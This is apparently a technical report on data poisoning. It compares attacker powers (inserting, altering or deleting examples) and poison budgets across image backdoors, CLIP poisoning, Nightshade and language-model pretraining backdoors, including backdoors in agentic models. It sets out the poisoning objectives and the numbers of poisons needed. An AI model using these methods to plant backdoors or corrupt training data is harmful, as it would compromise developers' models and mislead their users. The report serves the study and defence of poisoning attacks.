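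The two budgets trade off, so an attacker who uses a fainter patch needs more poisoned pictures. For a backdoor into the "dog" class, 75 poisoned pictures were enough when the patch was fully visible, at a strength of 255. When Turner and colleagues reduced the strength to 16, 32 or 64, 75 were no longer enough, but 300 were. They tested no counts in between, so the fainter patches may have needed anything up to four times as many pictures. When they tested all ten classes with the faintest patch and data augmentation, they again needed at least 300.

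Other experiments hold the number of poisons fixed and lower the perturbation cap. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lowered the cap for the label-consistent attack from 16 to 8, and its success rate fell from 86% to 10%. The success rate of convex polytope, a successor to feature collision that surrounds the target with several poisons, fell only from 88% to 80% when the cap went from 25.5 to 8. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time at a cap of 16 but 45% in a separate test at a cap of 8, though the choice of targets also differed.

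A tight limit on how much the attacker can change an input does little to protect a victim who trains only the last layer. Shafahi and Huang's single poison still succeeded every time when they capped the change at 2, because training can't undo the collision when the earlier layers are frozen.

Without a strict cap on changes to the input, a "clean-label" poison may no longer look like its labelled class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the feature collision attack as first published, which penalised large changes but did not limit them, one poisoned cat image was no longer recognisable as a cat. The convex polytope attack's original cap of 25.5 allowed an aeroplane image to be covered in noise.

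### Data that has no labels

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few examples and collects many more without labels. The model guesses the missing labels and, once it is confident enough, trains on its own guesses. An attacker who contributes unlabelled pictures can influence those guesses.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, did this with a chain of blended pictures. The chain starts at x′, a picture that the victim has labelled with the class the attacker wants, and ends at the target x*:

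x_α = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*, with α rising from 0 to 1

The model learns x′ first, because x′ has a label. It then gives the same label to the next picture in the chain, which is almost identical, trains on that guess, and moves on to the one after. Eventually the label reaches the target, which the attacker has included unlabelled at the end of the chain. In one run, the model classified x′ correctly after ten passes through the data and had mislabelled the target by the eightieth.

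Carlini's main tests poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures, or about 50 for CIFAR-10, 100 for STL-10 (a dataset built for semi-supervised learning) and 600 for SVHN, which has 604,388 pictures of house numbers. Against FixMatch, the most accurate training method he tried, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts on CIFAR-10, six of eight on STL-10 and seven of eight on SVHN. At 0.5%, or about 250, 500 and 3,000 pictures, every attempt succeeded. Because Carlini set the number of poisons as a share of each dataset, these results don't show whether the attack needed twelve times as many on SVHN as on CIFAR-10.

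Success also depended heavily on how the blends were spaced along the chain. With the same poison budget, 0.1% of CIFAR-10, one spacing succeeded in seven of eight attempts and another in none. The second failed because it left too few pictures near the target for the label to spread to it.

More accurate training methods were easier to attack. When Carlini poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against modern methods but rarely against older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. The attack also worked less well against modern methods when he deliberately made them less accurate. His explanation is that a better method extracts more meaning from unlabelled data, including the attacker's.

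Carlini sets no pixel limit for the attacker, because reviewing every unlabelled picture would defeat the purpose of collecting unlabelled data. A developer might still throw out obviously odd pictures, such as a half-blended frog and lorry. When Carlini used an image generator to make the intermediate pictures in the chain look more natural, nine of ten attacks succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

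Image-text training also uses no class labels. Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures taken from the web, by giving each picture and its caption similar internal representations. The caption serves as a label, but whoever posts a picture usually writes the caption too. The attacker is therefore closer to one with full control than to a clean-label attacker, and relies on nobody checking the pairs.

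Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models trained on 3 million captioned pictures from one dataset and 15 million from another, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean pictures. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), these were the first poisoning backdoors for CLIP, and a high success rate requires poisoning only 0.01% of the data, far below the usual share for labelled data. That is 300 pictures in the smaller dataset. Turner and colleagues also needed 300 pictures on CIFAR-10, where they made up 0.6% of the training data. The 2025 paper uses the same threat model and tries to detect the poisons. It notes that many existing defences rely on class labels, which captioned pictures don't have.

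### Do the attacks survive a change of conditions?

Many clean-label attacks worked in the papers that proposed them but failed under slightly different conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, usually with 100 trials per test. The table gives success rates in percent. The hidden-trigger backdoor in the last column makes poisons whose internal values in the model match those of triggered pictures from another class.

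| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, with augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker doesn't know the architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

The 88% in the third row and the 86% in the last are the original results, since those two attacks had already been tested under that condition. The paper's main text gives 19%, not 12%, for convex polytope with augmentation.

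A developer might make any of these changes as an ordinary choice rather than as a defence, without thinking about poisoning. Just flipping the target picture left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a real car.

The objection is weaker against some attacks than the table suggests. The label-consistent backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1% with augmentation, but Schwarzschild and colleagues had placed the patch in one corner, where a crop or flip can remove or move it. Turner and colleagues had already reported that this version fails with augmentation. They put the patch in all four corners instead, and augmentation then made their attack stronger.

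Gradient matching also outperformed the older methods in the benchmark's from-scratch test on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons and a cap of 8, its success rate averaged 26% over three architectures, and none of the other five attacks passed 3%. Most of its successes were on ResNet-18, the network the attacker had used to design the poisons. Geiping and colleagues raised the average to 41% by designing poisons on all three architectures at once. Zeng and colleagues also trained their victim models from scratch with augmentation, but they strengthened the trigger at test time, which makes the Narcissus results hard to compare with the benchmark's.

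Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the poison share is a fair way to state a budget. They kept the share at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 pictures with 5 poisons to 50,000 with 500. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The label-consistent backdoor's stayed below 10% until the dataset reached 20,000, then climbed to 92%. When they repeated the test with every attack under the same benchmark conditions, they found no consistent trend. They concluded that a percentage alone doesn't allow fair comparisons between attacks.

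That conclusion holds, but it doesn't show that the poison count is the right unit, because the count and the dataset size rose together. Model quality may have changed too. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached only 60% accuracy, so the smallest datasets would have produced poor classifiers even without poison.

A further test kept the dataset at 2,500 pictures and increased only the number of poisons, from 25 to 250. Feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93% when the attacker knew the victim's network, but only from 7% to 17% when the attacker didn't. The label-consistent backdoor's success rate stayed below 7% throughout.

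To estimate how many poisons an attacker could place, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who poisoned 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset such as ImageNet would control about 0.01% of the dataset. Gradient matching takes all its poisons from one class, so its budget of 0.05% of ImageNet amounts to about half of an average class.

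## Is altering existing examples more powerful than adding new ones?

Suppose a model classifies an input by majority vote among the training examples within a fixed distance of it, and all 21 of those examples are labelled A. An attacker who can flip labels needs 11 flips to change the answer to B, which makes the vote 11 to 10. An attacker who can only insert examples needs to add 22 labelled B, because the 21 votes for A remain. Each flip closes the gap by two, because it takes a vote from A and gives it to B, while each insertion closes it by one.

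Deletion also closes the gap by one, but only works if there are already some votes for B.

| Votes at the start | Flips needed | Insertions needed | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for A, 0 for B | 11 | 22 | Impossible |
| 60 for A, 40 for B | 11 | 21 | 21 |

The advantage of flipping depends on how the classifier selects the examples that vote. Many classifiers use a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of every example within a fixed distance. If that number is 21 and all 21 neighbours are A, the attacker can insert 11 B examples very close to the input. These displace the 11 furthest A examples, so B wins 11 to 10. Each insertion adds a B vote and removes an A vote, which has the same effect as a flip.

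*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for both k-nearest-neighbor and fixed-distance classifiers. If the winning label leads by g votes, the prediction survives up to ⌈g/2⌉ − 1 poisoned examples, whether the attacker modifies, adds or removes them. For a lead of 21, that is 10 examples. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so an attacker who can only insert examples would need about twice that many to change a fixed-distance classifier's prediction.

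Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, compared replacing, inserting and deleting examples in MNIST, a set of 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits. They used a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the k training examples closest to it. The number of replacements or insertions needed to change a prediction rose almost in proportion to k. Deletion took far more examples, probably because a digit's nearest neighbours mostly share its class, so an attacker has to remove many of them before another class can win.

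The same comparison can be made for neural networks using gradients. In Direct Preference Optimization, a flip removes the honest comparison's push on the parameters and adds the reversed one, and the weights on these two pushes sum to 1. Inserting a reversed copy only adds the reversed push. If the model is undecided between the two responses, each weight is ½ and the insertion has half the effect of a flip. Once the model strongly prefers the response the rater chose, the honest push has a weight near 0, so the attacker gains little by removing it and the insertion has nearly the full effect of a flip.

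### Four formal models

Theorists defined versions of these attackers long before anyone poisoned a neural network. Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993. In this model, the attacker controls each training example independently with probability η and can replace the controlled examples with anything, including new features and labels. In nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole training set first and chooses which examples to replace. In both models, the attacker replaces about ηn of the n examples.

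In a training set of 50,000 pictures split equally into ten classes, with η at 1%, both attackers replace about 500 pictures. Under malicious noise, the attacker can't choose which pictures to replace, so the victim loses about 50 clean pictures from each class. Under nasty noise, the attacker can choose, so all 500 lost pictures can be dogs.

Statistics has a similar pair of models, usually for data without labels. In Huber's contamination model, which dates from the 1960s, the data come from a mixture:

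P = (1 − η) · D + η · N

Here D is the honest distribution and N is any distribution the attacker chooses. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects n honestly drawn samples and replaces up to ηn of them. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes strong contamination as the unlabelled-data counterpart of nasty noise.

| Formal model | Who chooses which clean examples disappear? | Closest practical power |
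|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Chance | Insertion |
| Huber contamination | Chance | Insertion |
| Nasty noise | The attacker | Modification |
| Strong contamination | The attacker | Modification |

Malicious noise corresponds to insertion even though the attacker replaces examples, because the replaced examples are chosen at random and the rest are still a fair sample of the honest data. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe the malicious attacker as, roughly, someone who receives (1 − η)n clean examples and adds ηn more. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) makes the same distinction between the statistical models, in that a Huber attacker can only add points, while a strong attacker can also remove them.

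The formal models differ from real attacks in a few ways. A Huber attacker must choose N before seeing any data, and a malicious-noise attacker sees only the examples that have arrived so far, but a real attacker who inserts pictures into a public dataset may have downloaded all of it first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines a version of insertion in which the attacker sees all the clean points before adding any, which fits this case better. For modification, nasty noise gives the attacker full control of each chosen example, so it overstates the power of someone who can only flip labels or only retouch pixels.

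Seeing the data first is a separate power from being able to remove some of it. According to *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), attackers who look first and those who commit in advance are equivalent for insertion, deletion and replacement, provided the defender can collect up to polynomially more data. This extra data requirement can be substantial. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies testing the mean of a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, where an attacker who looks first forces the defender to use polynomially more samples at the same η.

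### Does choosing what disappears help the attacker?

Nasty noise is at least as hard to learn from as malicious noise at the same rate η. Blanc and colleagues asked how much harder it is for efficient (polynomial-time) algorithms. With unlimited computing time, the difference is small. A brute-force search for the function that agrees with the most examples achieves error within a constant multiple of η under either kind of noise, although the best constants differ by about a factor of two.

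For efficient algorithms, the answer depends on whether the learner has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs. If it does, nasty noise is essentially no harder. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions with error e under malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate with error

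1.01 · ( e(1 − η) + η )

If η is 1% and e is 2%, this comes to about 3%. The tolerable noise rate stays the same, but the error rises by roughly η.

The proof treats a modification as a removal followed by an addition. The original algorithm can already handle the additions. The clean examples left after the removals still have correct labels, so the removals only change the distribution of inputs, and an algorithm that works for every distribution also works for the new one. The extra η in the error covers the inputs whose training examples the attacker removed, since the learner may get all of those wrong.

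If the learner only has to handle one known distribution, this argument fails, because the removals can produce a distribution the algorithm wasn't designed for. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap in this setting can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, such as 100, there is a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/100, where guessing gives 50%. The result assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

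For each function in the proof, the labels on some inputs spell out a codeword bit by bit, with many inputs repeating each bit. The labels on the other inputs look random to anyone without a key, which the learner can derive from the codeword. The malicious attacker can add examples that give a bit the wrong value, but the learner also sees examples with the right value, so it detects the contradiction and treats the bit as missing. It can still recover the codeword when many bits are missing. The nasty attacker changes the bit itself, so there is no contradiction. Because the codewords are mostly zeros, this attacker has enough budget to turn every 1 into a 0, and the learner then receives the same string of zeros whatever the codeword was.

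Blanc and colleagues built this class for the proof and call it artificial. It is an open question whether any natural learning problem has the same gap, so the result is not evidence that modification is 100 times as dangerous in practice. It is still a reason not to assume that a defence against insertion also works against modification.

They also found that the gap is exactly a factor of two for a broad group of algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. Adding both (x, A) and (x, B) to the training set doesn't change the result of such an algorithm. Any efficient algorithm of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two can't be improved.

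In the opening vote, an inserting attacker needs two copies of an example, both labelled B, to imitate one flip from A to B. The first copy cancels the original, and the second adds a vote for B. Eleven flips therefore take 22 insertions to match. Certified defences that split the data among several models also count one modification as two changes, but for a different reason.

A neural network trained in the usual way doesn't belong to this group. A contradictory pair pushes its confidence on that input towards 50% instead of cancelling out, so the theorem doesn't give a factor of two for neural networks.

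### A factor of two can matter a lot

The number two comes up again in statistics. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced a set of samples. They measured difficulty by the number of samples a tester needs to keep the sum of its two worst-case error rates below 1/10. Writing n_add(η) for that number when the attacker can add a share η, and n_mod(η) for when the attacker can both add and remove, they proved that, up to constant factors,

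n_add(η) ≤ n_mod(η) ≤ n_add(2η)

So a tester who can withstand 2% insertion can also withstand 1% modification with a similar amount of data. As with the algorithms that ignore contradictions, the factor of two cannot be reduced in some cases. The result still holds, with a little slack in η, if the attacker sees the samples first.

The number of samples needed can depend very sharply on η. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in η multiplies that number by a polynomial factor. They also showed that a test calibrated for an η slightly below the true one can fail completely. The sum of its error rates then tends to 1 as the data grow, which is no better than tossing a coin. A defender who has prepared for 1% insertion but faces 1% modification has underestimated the attacker by up to a factor of two, which is much more than the small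 differences in η in these results.

For some problems, no constant factor is known to make up the difference between adding and altering data. Vallinayagam and colleagues cite an earlier result on estimating the mean of a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. It shows that, for broad families of efficient algorithms, the number of samples needed at the same η can be super-polynomially larger against an attacker who can also remove data than against one who can only add it.

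### Deletion alone

An attacker who only deletes examples biases the training set through what is missing. Every remaining example is genuine and has its original label, so there is no poisoned example for a reviewer to find.

Suppose 100 training emails mention an invoice, 60 of them legitimate and 40 spam. A filter that goes by the majority lets such emails through. If the attacker deletes 21 of the legitimate ones, 39 legitimate and 40 spam emails remain, and the filter starts blocking emails that mention an invoice.

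Vallinayagam and colleagues describe deletion as selective censoring. The attacker keeps each sample x with some probability a(x), which can be lower for samples they dislike. At level η, the attacker must keep at least a fraction 1/(1 + η) of the data on average, so no kind of example can become more than 1 + η times as common as it was. At η = 10%, the attacker can delete about 9% of the data, and a category that made up 40% of it can grow to at most 44%. In their testing problem, deletion has almost the same power as insertion. Deletion at a rate slightly above η is at least as hard to withstand as insertion at η, up to constant factors in the number of samples.

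In other problems, deleting examples is more powerful than adding them. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) considers a learner who has to work out which distribution, from a known collection, produced the data. The paper constructs a collection in which each distribution occasionally produces a marker that no other distribution produces. Learning is easy with honest data, because a single marker identifies the distribution. The attacker only has to delete the markers, which takes a small budget because they can be very rare. Blanc and colleagues note that for a learner with unlimited computing time, deletion can make such problems harder, but adding false data doesn't.

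These results are consistent with the MNIST experiment, in which deletion was by far the weakest operation. MNIST has thousands of similar pictures of each digit, so the attacker has to delete many of them to change one prediction. A few deletions can be enough when the information relevant to a prediction appears in only a few examples.

### Small changes to nearly everything

Modification can also affect a much larger share of the training set than the few per cent that most attacks use. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that people alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company that collects them without permission can't train a useful model on them. In poisoning terms, the owner of the data is a clean-label attacker who can change every example but may alter each pixel value by no more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

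The method finds the change δ to each picture x by solving

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L( f(x + δ, θ), y ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of a stand-in network and y for the correct label. The label-consistent backdoor altered pictures to raise the network's loss, so that it would rely on the patch. Here both steps lower the loss. An example with a loss near zero contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network has almost nothing left to learn from it.

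Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the pictures altered. For comparison, they trained another on only the unaltered pictures.

| Share of pictures altered | Test accuracy, trained on all pictures | Test accuracy, trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
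| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Altering the first 80% of the pictures lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, and altering the remaining 20% lowered it by another 67. At every share, the network did about as well when trained on the mixture as when trained on the clean pictures alone (last column), or slightly better. The first drop was small because altering pictures had roughly the same effect as deleting them, rather than misleading the network, and 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures are enough to train a fairly good classifier.

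An attacker who could only insert pictures would fail with this method. To reach 80% altered pictures, they would have to add 200,000 to the original 50,000, and the model could still learn from all 50,000 clean pictures.

The method works much better when one person controls all the training examples of a class. When Huang and colleagues altered every bird picture in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the dataset, a network trained on it could not recognise birds, though the other nine classes were hardly affected. In a face recognition test, they altered the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also contained 10,525 others. The system recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a system that judged whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other people's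 photographs.

The company can also undo much of the effect. Ordinary data augmentation raised accuracy on the fully altered CIFAR-10 to at most 58.5%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to increase the loss, worked better. Huang and colleagues could hold accuracy down only to 79% against it, even with slightly larger changes to the pictures. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that a network trained this way on the altered pictures can match one trained on clean data, and proposes a different kind of noise designed to remain effective under this training.

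### Stated and tested powers

Papers often test a different attacker power from the one they describe. Souly and colleagues define their attacker as someone who can "modify" a fixed number of training examples, but in their pretraining experiments they insert newly written documents into the clean data. Gao and colleagues, who state which operation they are using each time, prove their main positive results for an attacker who replaces examples, then test neural networks by adding mislabeled copies of the target.

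An attack that succeeds by inserting examples will nearly always succeed by replacing the same number, since the only other difference is the loss of a few clean examples. Souly and colleagues' attack therefore needs less power than their threat model allows. However, an attack that works by replacing examples may not work by insertion alone, because it may depend on what it removed. A defence that stops insertions may also miss replacements.

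For a backdoor with a small budget, the removals probably contribute very little. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training without a random fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Souly and colleagues' smallest pretraining set contained about six billion tokens, so losing a few hundred ordinary documents would make no noticeable difference. The clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so none of them directly contradicts the backdoor. Modification should have a larger advantage when the attacker wants to change what a model learns about an obscure person or product. If only a dozen clean documents mention the subject, an attacker who can rewrite all twelve leaves nothing to contradict the false version, while one who can only add documents leaves the accurate versions in the training set.

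## What exactly does a poison budget count?

A poison budget can be a share of the whole training set, of one class, of one concept or of all the tokens. It can also be a number of documents, tokens, distinct texts or exposures (the number of times the model trains on a poisoned example). Papers use different measures, so budgets that look alike can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Documents and tokens

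Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models of four sizes, using 250 documents each time. The documents average about 1,680 tokens, or about 420,000 in total. The main datasets were compute-optimal, with about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. Larger models therefore get more clean data, and the same 420,000 tokens become a smaller share of the training data.

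| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues give the shares for the smallest and largest models. The other shares and the last column are arithmetic.

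The token count covers everything in a poisoned document, including the ordinary text at the start. It also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Under Souly and colleagues' recipe, a document should average about 775 tokens, with 650 of gibberish and perhaps 125 of ordinary text. The figure of 1,680 is more than twice that, probably because they drew the gibberish from one tokenizer's vocabulary and counted it with another tokenizer, which splits random text into more tokens.

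Document counts can mislead when documents differ in length. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models that they then trained to run commands on a user's computer. They set their budget as a share of tokens, and the smallest for their main 4-billion-parameter model was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 2,500 documents. That works out to 500,000 tokens, about 200 per document, and it left only a weak backdoor.

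| Experiment | Documents | Tokens per document | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 200 | 500,000 | 0.0005% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 250 | 200 | 50,000 | 0.00005% |

Hu and colleagues use 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250, but these contain only about a fifth more tokens in total. When both papers use 250 documents, Souly and colleagues' attacker has about eight times as much text.

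The better unit depends on what the model has to learn. If it has to link a trigger to a behaviour, ten short documents that each show the link once may teach it better than one long document that shows it once. If the behaviour itself is hard to produce, the longer document gives the model more text to learn it from.

A budget can also apply to one attack or to all of them together. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 paper on running many experiments in a single pretraining run, planted two backdoors in the same model. One had a budget of 0.1% of the pretraining data and the other 0.01%, so the combined budget was 0.11%.

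### Classes and concepts

As in the earlier dog-picture example, measuring poison as a share of the whole training set can understate an attack, because poison competes mainly with clean data on the same subject. For a classifier, the number of pictures in the class is a natural denominator because each picture belongs to exactly one class. Training data for image generators has captions instead of classes, and a single caption can mention a dog, a car and a style of painting.

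In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used this to attack text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion. Their attacker picks a concept, such as "dog", and tries to make the model draw something else, such as a cat, whenever a user asks for a dog. The attack needs no trigger. The attacker can only insert captioned pictures into the training data and has no access to the training process.

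Shan and colleagues first counted how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions (0.04%). "Dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions.

Counting only captions that contain the word can understate how many pictures the poison must compete with, because a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model about dogs. Shan and colleagues made a second count that included captions with related words. The share for "neon" rose from 0.024% to 0.93%, or from about 144,000 pictures to 5.6 million, while the share for "anime" rose only from 0.027% to 0.036%. The second count better predicted the success of their attacks. The boundary of a concept is still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide how similar two words must be to count as related.

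### How Nightshade works

The simplest attack on the concept "dog" pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tested this attack on a model they trained from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures, of which an average of 2,260 related to each attacked concept. With 500 mismatched pairs, an automatic classifier judged that 77% of the pictures the model generated showed the wrong thing. With 1,000 pairs, the figure rose to 92%. A filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the mismatched pairs.

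Nightshade replaces the cat pictures with slightly altered dog pictures, so that the captions look correct. The attacker first asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat", which gives a typical cat picture xᵃ. They then take a real dog picture x and look for the change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

F is the output of the generator's image encoder. The first term moves the encoder's output for the altered dog picture towards its output for a cat picture. The second term adds a penalty only when ‖δ‖, which measures how different the altered and original dog pictures look to a person, exceeds p, and α sets the size of that penalty. The idea is the same as in feature collision, but the victim is an image generator instead of a classifier.

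Nightshade also needs fewer pictures than the simple attack. Ordinary dog pictures vary in their captions, poses and backgrounds, so their effects on the model partly cancel. A Nightshade attacker picks captions that focus on dogs and aims every picture at a typical cat, so the poisoned pictures all change the model in nearly the same way. Across four models, 50 poisoned pictures gave success rates of about 70 to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

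The number of poisons needed depends on how much clean data there is about the concept. When Shan and colleagues added more clean pictures related to a concept, the number of poisons needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of the related clean pictures. This figure is rough, because 2% of the original 2,260 pictures is about 45, but even 50 poisons were generally not enough to reach 90%.

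### What were the hundred images competing with?

The best-known result, that about a hundred poisoned pictures can change a concept in Stable Diffusion, comes from a different setting. Shan and colleagues started with models that other developers had already trained on around 600 million pictures or more, including an average of 986,000 related to each concept. They then trained them further on 100,000 new pictures plus the poisoned ones.

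If all the earlier pictures counted equally, the 2% figure would imply nearly 20,000 poisons per concept. One or two hundred were enough, so the clean pictures in the update probably matter much more than those from the original training. If the update had the same mix of subjects as the original data, it would contain only about 164 clean pictures related to an average concept. A hundred poisons would then make up 38% of the related pictures. (The paper's appendix gives the size of the update as 50,000 pictures, which would raise this to 55%.)

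The next table compares these budgets with those of two CIFAR-10 backdoors from earlier in the report. All the shares are calculated, and the last one assumes the same mix of subjects.

| Attack | Poisons | Share of training set | Share of class or concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent backdoor | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Narcissus backdoor | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Mismatched pairs, trained from scratch | 500 | 0.05% | 18% |
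| Nightshade, trained from scratch | 100 | 0.01% | 4% |
| Nightshade, updating a trained model | 100 | 0.1% | 38% |

Narcissus and the mismatched pairs both use 0.05% of the training set, but the pairs make up a much larger share of the data they compete with. The attacker using the pairs also has a harder task, because making "dog" mean "cat" requires outweighing the correct examples of dogs, while a backdoor only has to add a response to a trigger.

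Damaging the whole model takes a much larger budget. Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts in one model with 100 poisons each, 25,000 in total, and the quality of its pictures fell sharply even for prompts they had not attacked. In an update with 100,000 clean pictures, those poisons would make up 20% of the training data, about the share that Shan and colleagues cite for indiscriminate attacks on classifiers.

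### Later tests of Nightshade

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade to help artists discourage companies from training on their work without permission. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool, almost nine million times. Many poisoned pictures could still have little effect if artists spread them thinly over thousands of concepts.

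Only the pictures that survive filtering count. In Shan and colleagues' own tests, removing the pictures with the highest training loss caught 47% of 300 poisons, but the success rate fell by less than five percentage points because the remaining 159 were still enough. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did far better by using the protection tools to make poisoned examples and training a network to recognise and remove the added pattern. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this works because the patterns are more regular than the pictures they cover.

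LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to put about 500,000 poisoned pictures into a dataset for 100 to escape detection. Artists therefore gain little from Nightshade against a developer who uses such a filter. However, the developer has to run the filter on every picture, and a new kind of poison might evade it.

Other tests measure the poison budget in a different unit or assume a different attacker. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tests a more robust image encoder against Nightshade, varying the share of poisons in a set of 10,000 pictures. A hundred poisons would be 1% of that set, ten times their share of Shan and colleagues' update. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 500 concept-changing backdoors in one image generator with about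 95% success and little loss of picture quality. But their attackers fine-tune the model themselves, so the result doesn't show how many pictures an attacker would have to slip into another developer's data.

### From published pages to training updates

Not every page that an attacker publishes reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted content gets through crawling and filtering. The paper studies content that attackers post in public discussions on other people's websites. Even the number of poisoned documents is ambiguous there, because a long page with one poisoned comment is mostly clean.

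Developers also commonly remove duplicates. If an attacker posts one text on 2,500 pages, removing exact duplicates leaves one copy. The relevant count is then the number of distinct texts, and removing near-duplicates lowers it further if the attacker changed only a few words in each. Hu and colleagues' attack would be hard to stop this way. They used a language model to write poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which allows 500,000 combinations. They wanted this variety so that the backdoor would work in many situations, but it also makes the documents less likely to match one another.

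Removing duplicates can help an attacker by shrinking the clean data. Suppose 1,000 clean pages mention a small company, but 900 of them are copies of ten press releases. An attacker adds 20 distinct pages, about 2% of the total. After duplicates are removed, 110 clean pages remain and the attacker's share rises to about 15%.

The number of exposures depends on how many times the developer trains on each example. Hu and colleagues made one pass over the data, so 2,500 documents gave 2,500 exposures. Developers usually train image classifiers for many passes. Over 80 passes, 500 poisoned pictures give 40,000 exposures, but their share of the training data stays the same.

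Two poison budgets can have the same number of poisoned documents and the same total training tokens, yet differ because one developer repeats the data. For example, one developer trains once on 260 billion different tokens, and another trains twice on 130 billion. Both datasets contain the same 250 poisoned documents. The second model trains on each of them twice, and its poison share is 0.00032% instead of 0.00016%. Repeating a document probably teaches the model less than adding a new one would, because the model has already partly learned the text.

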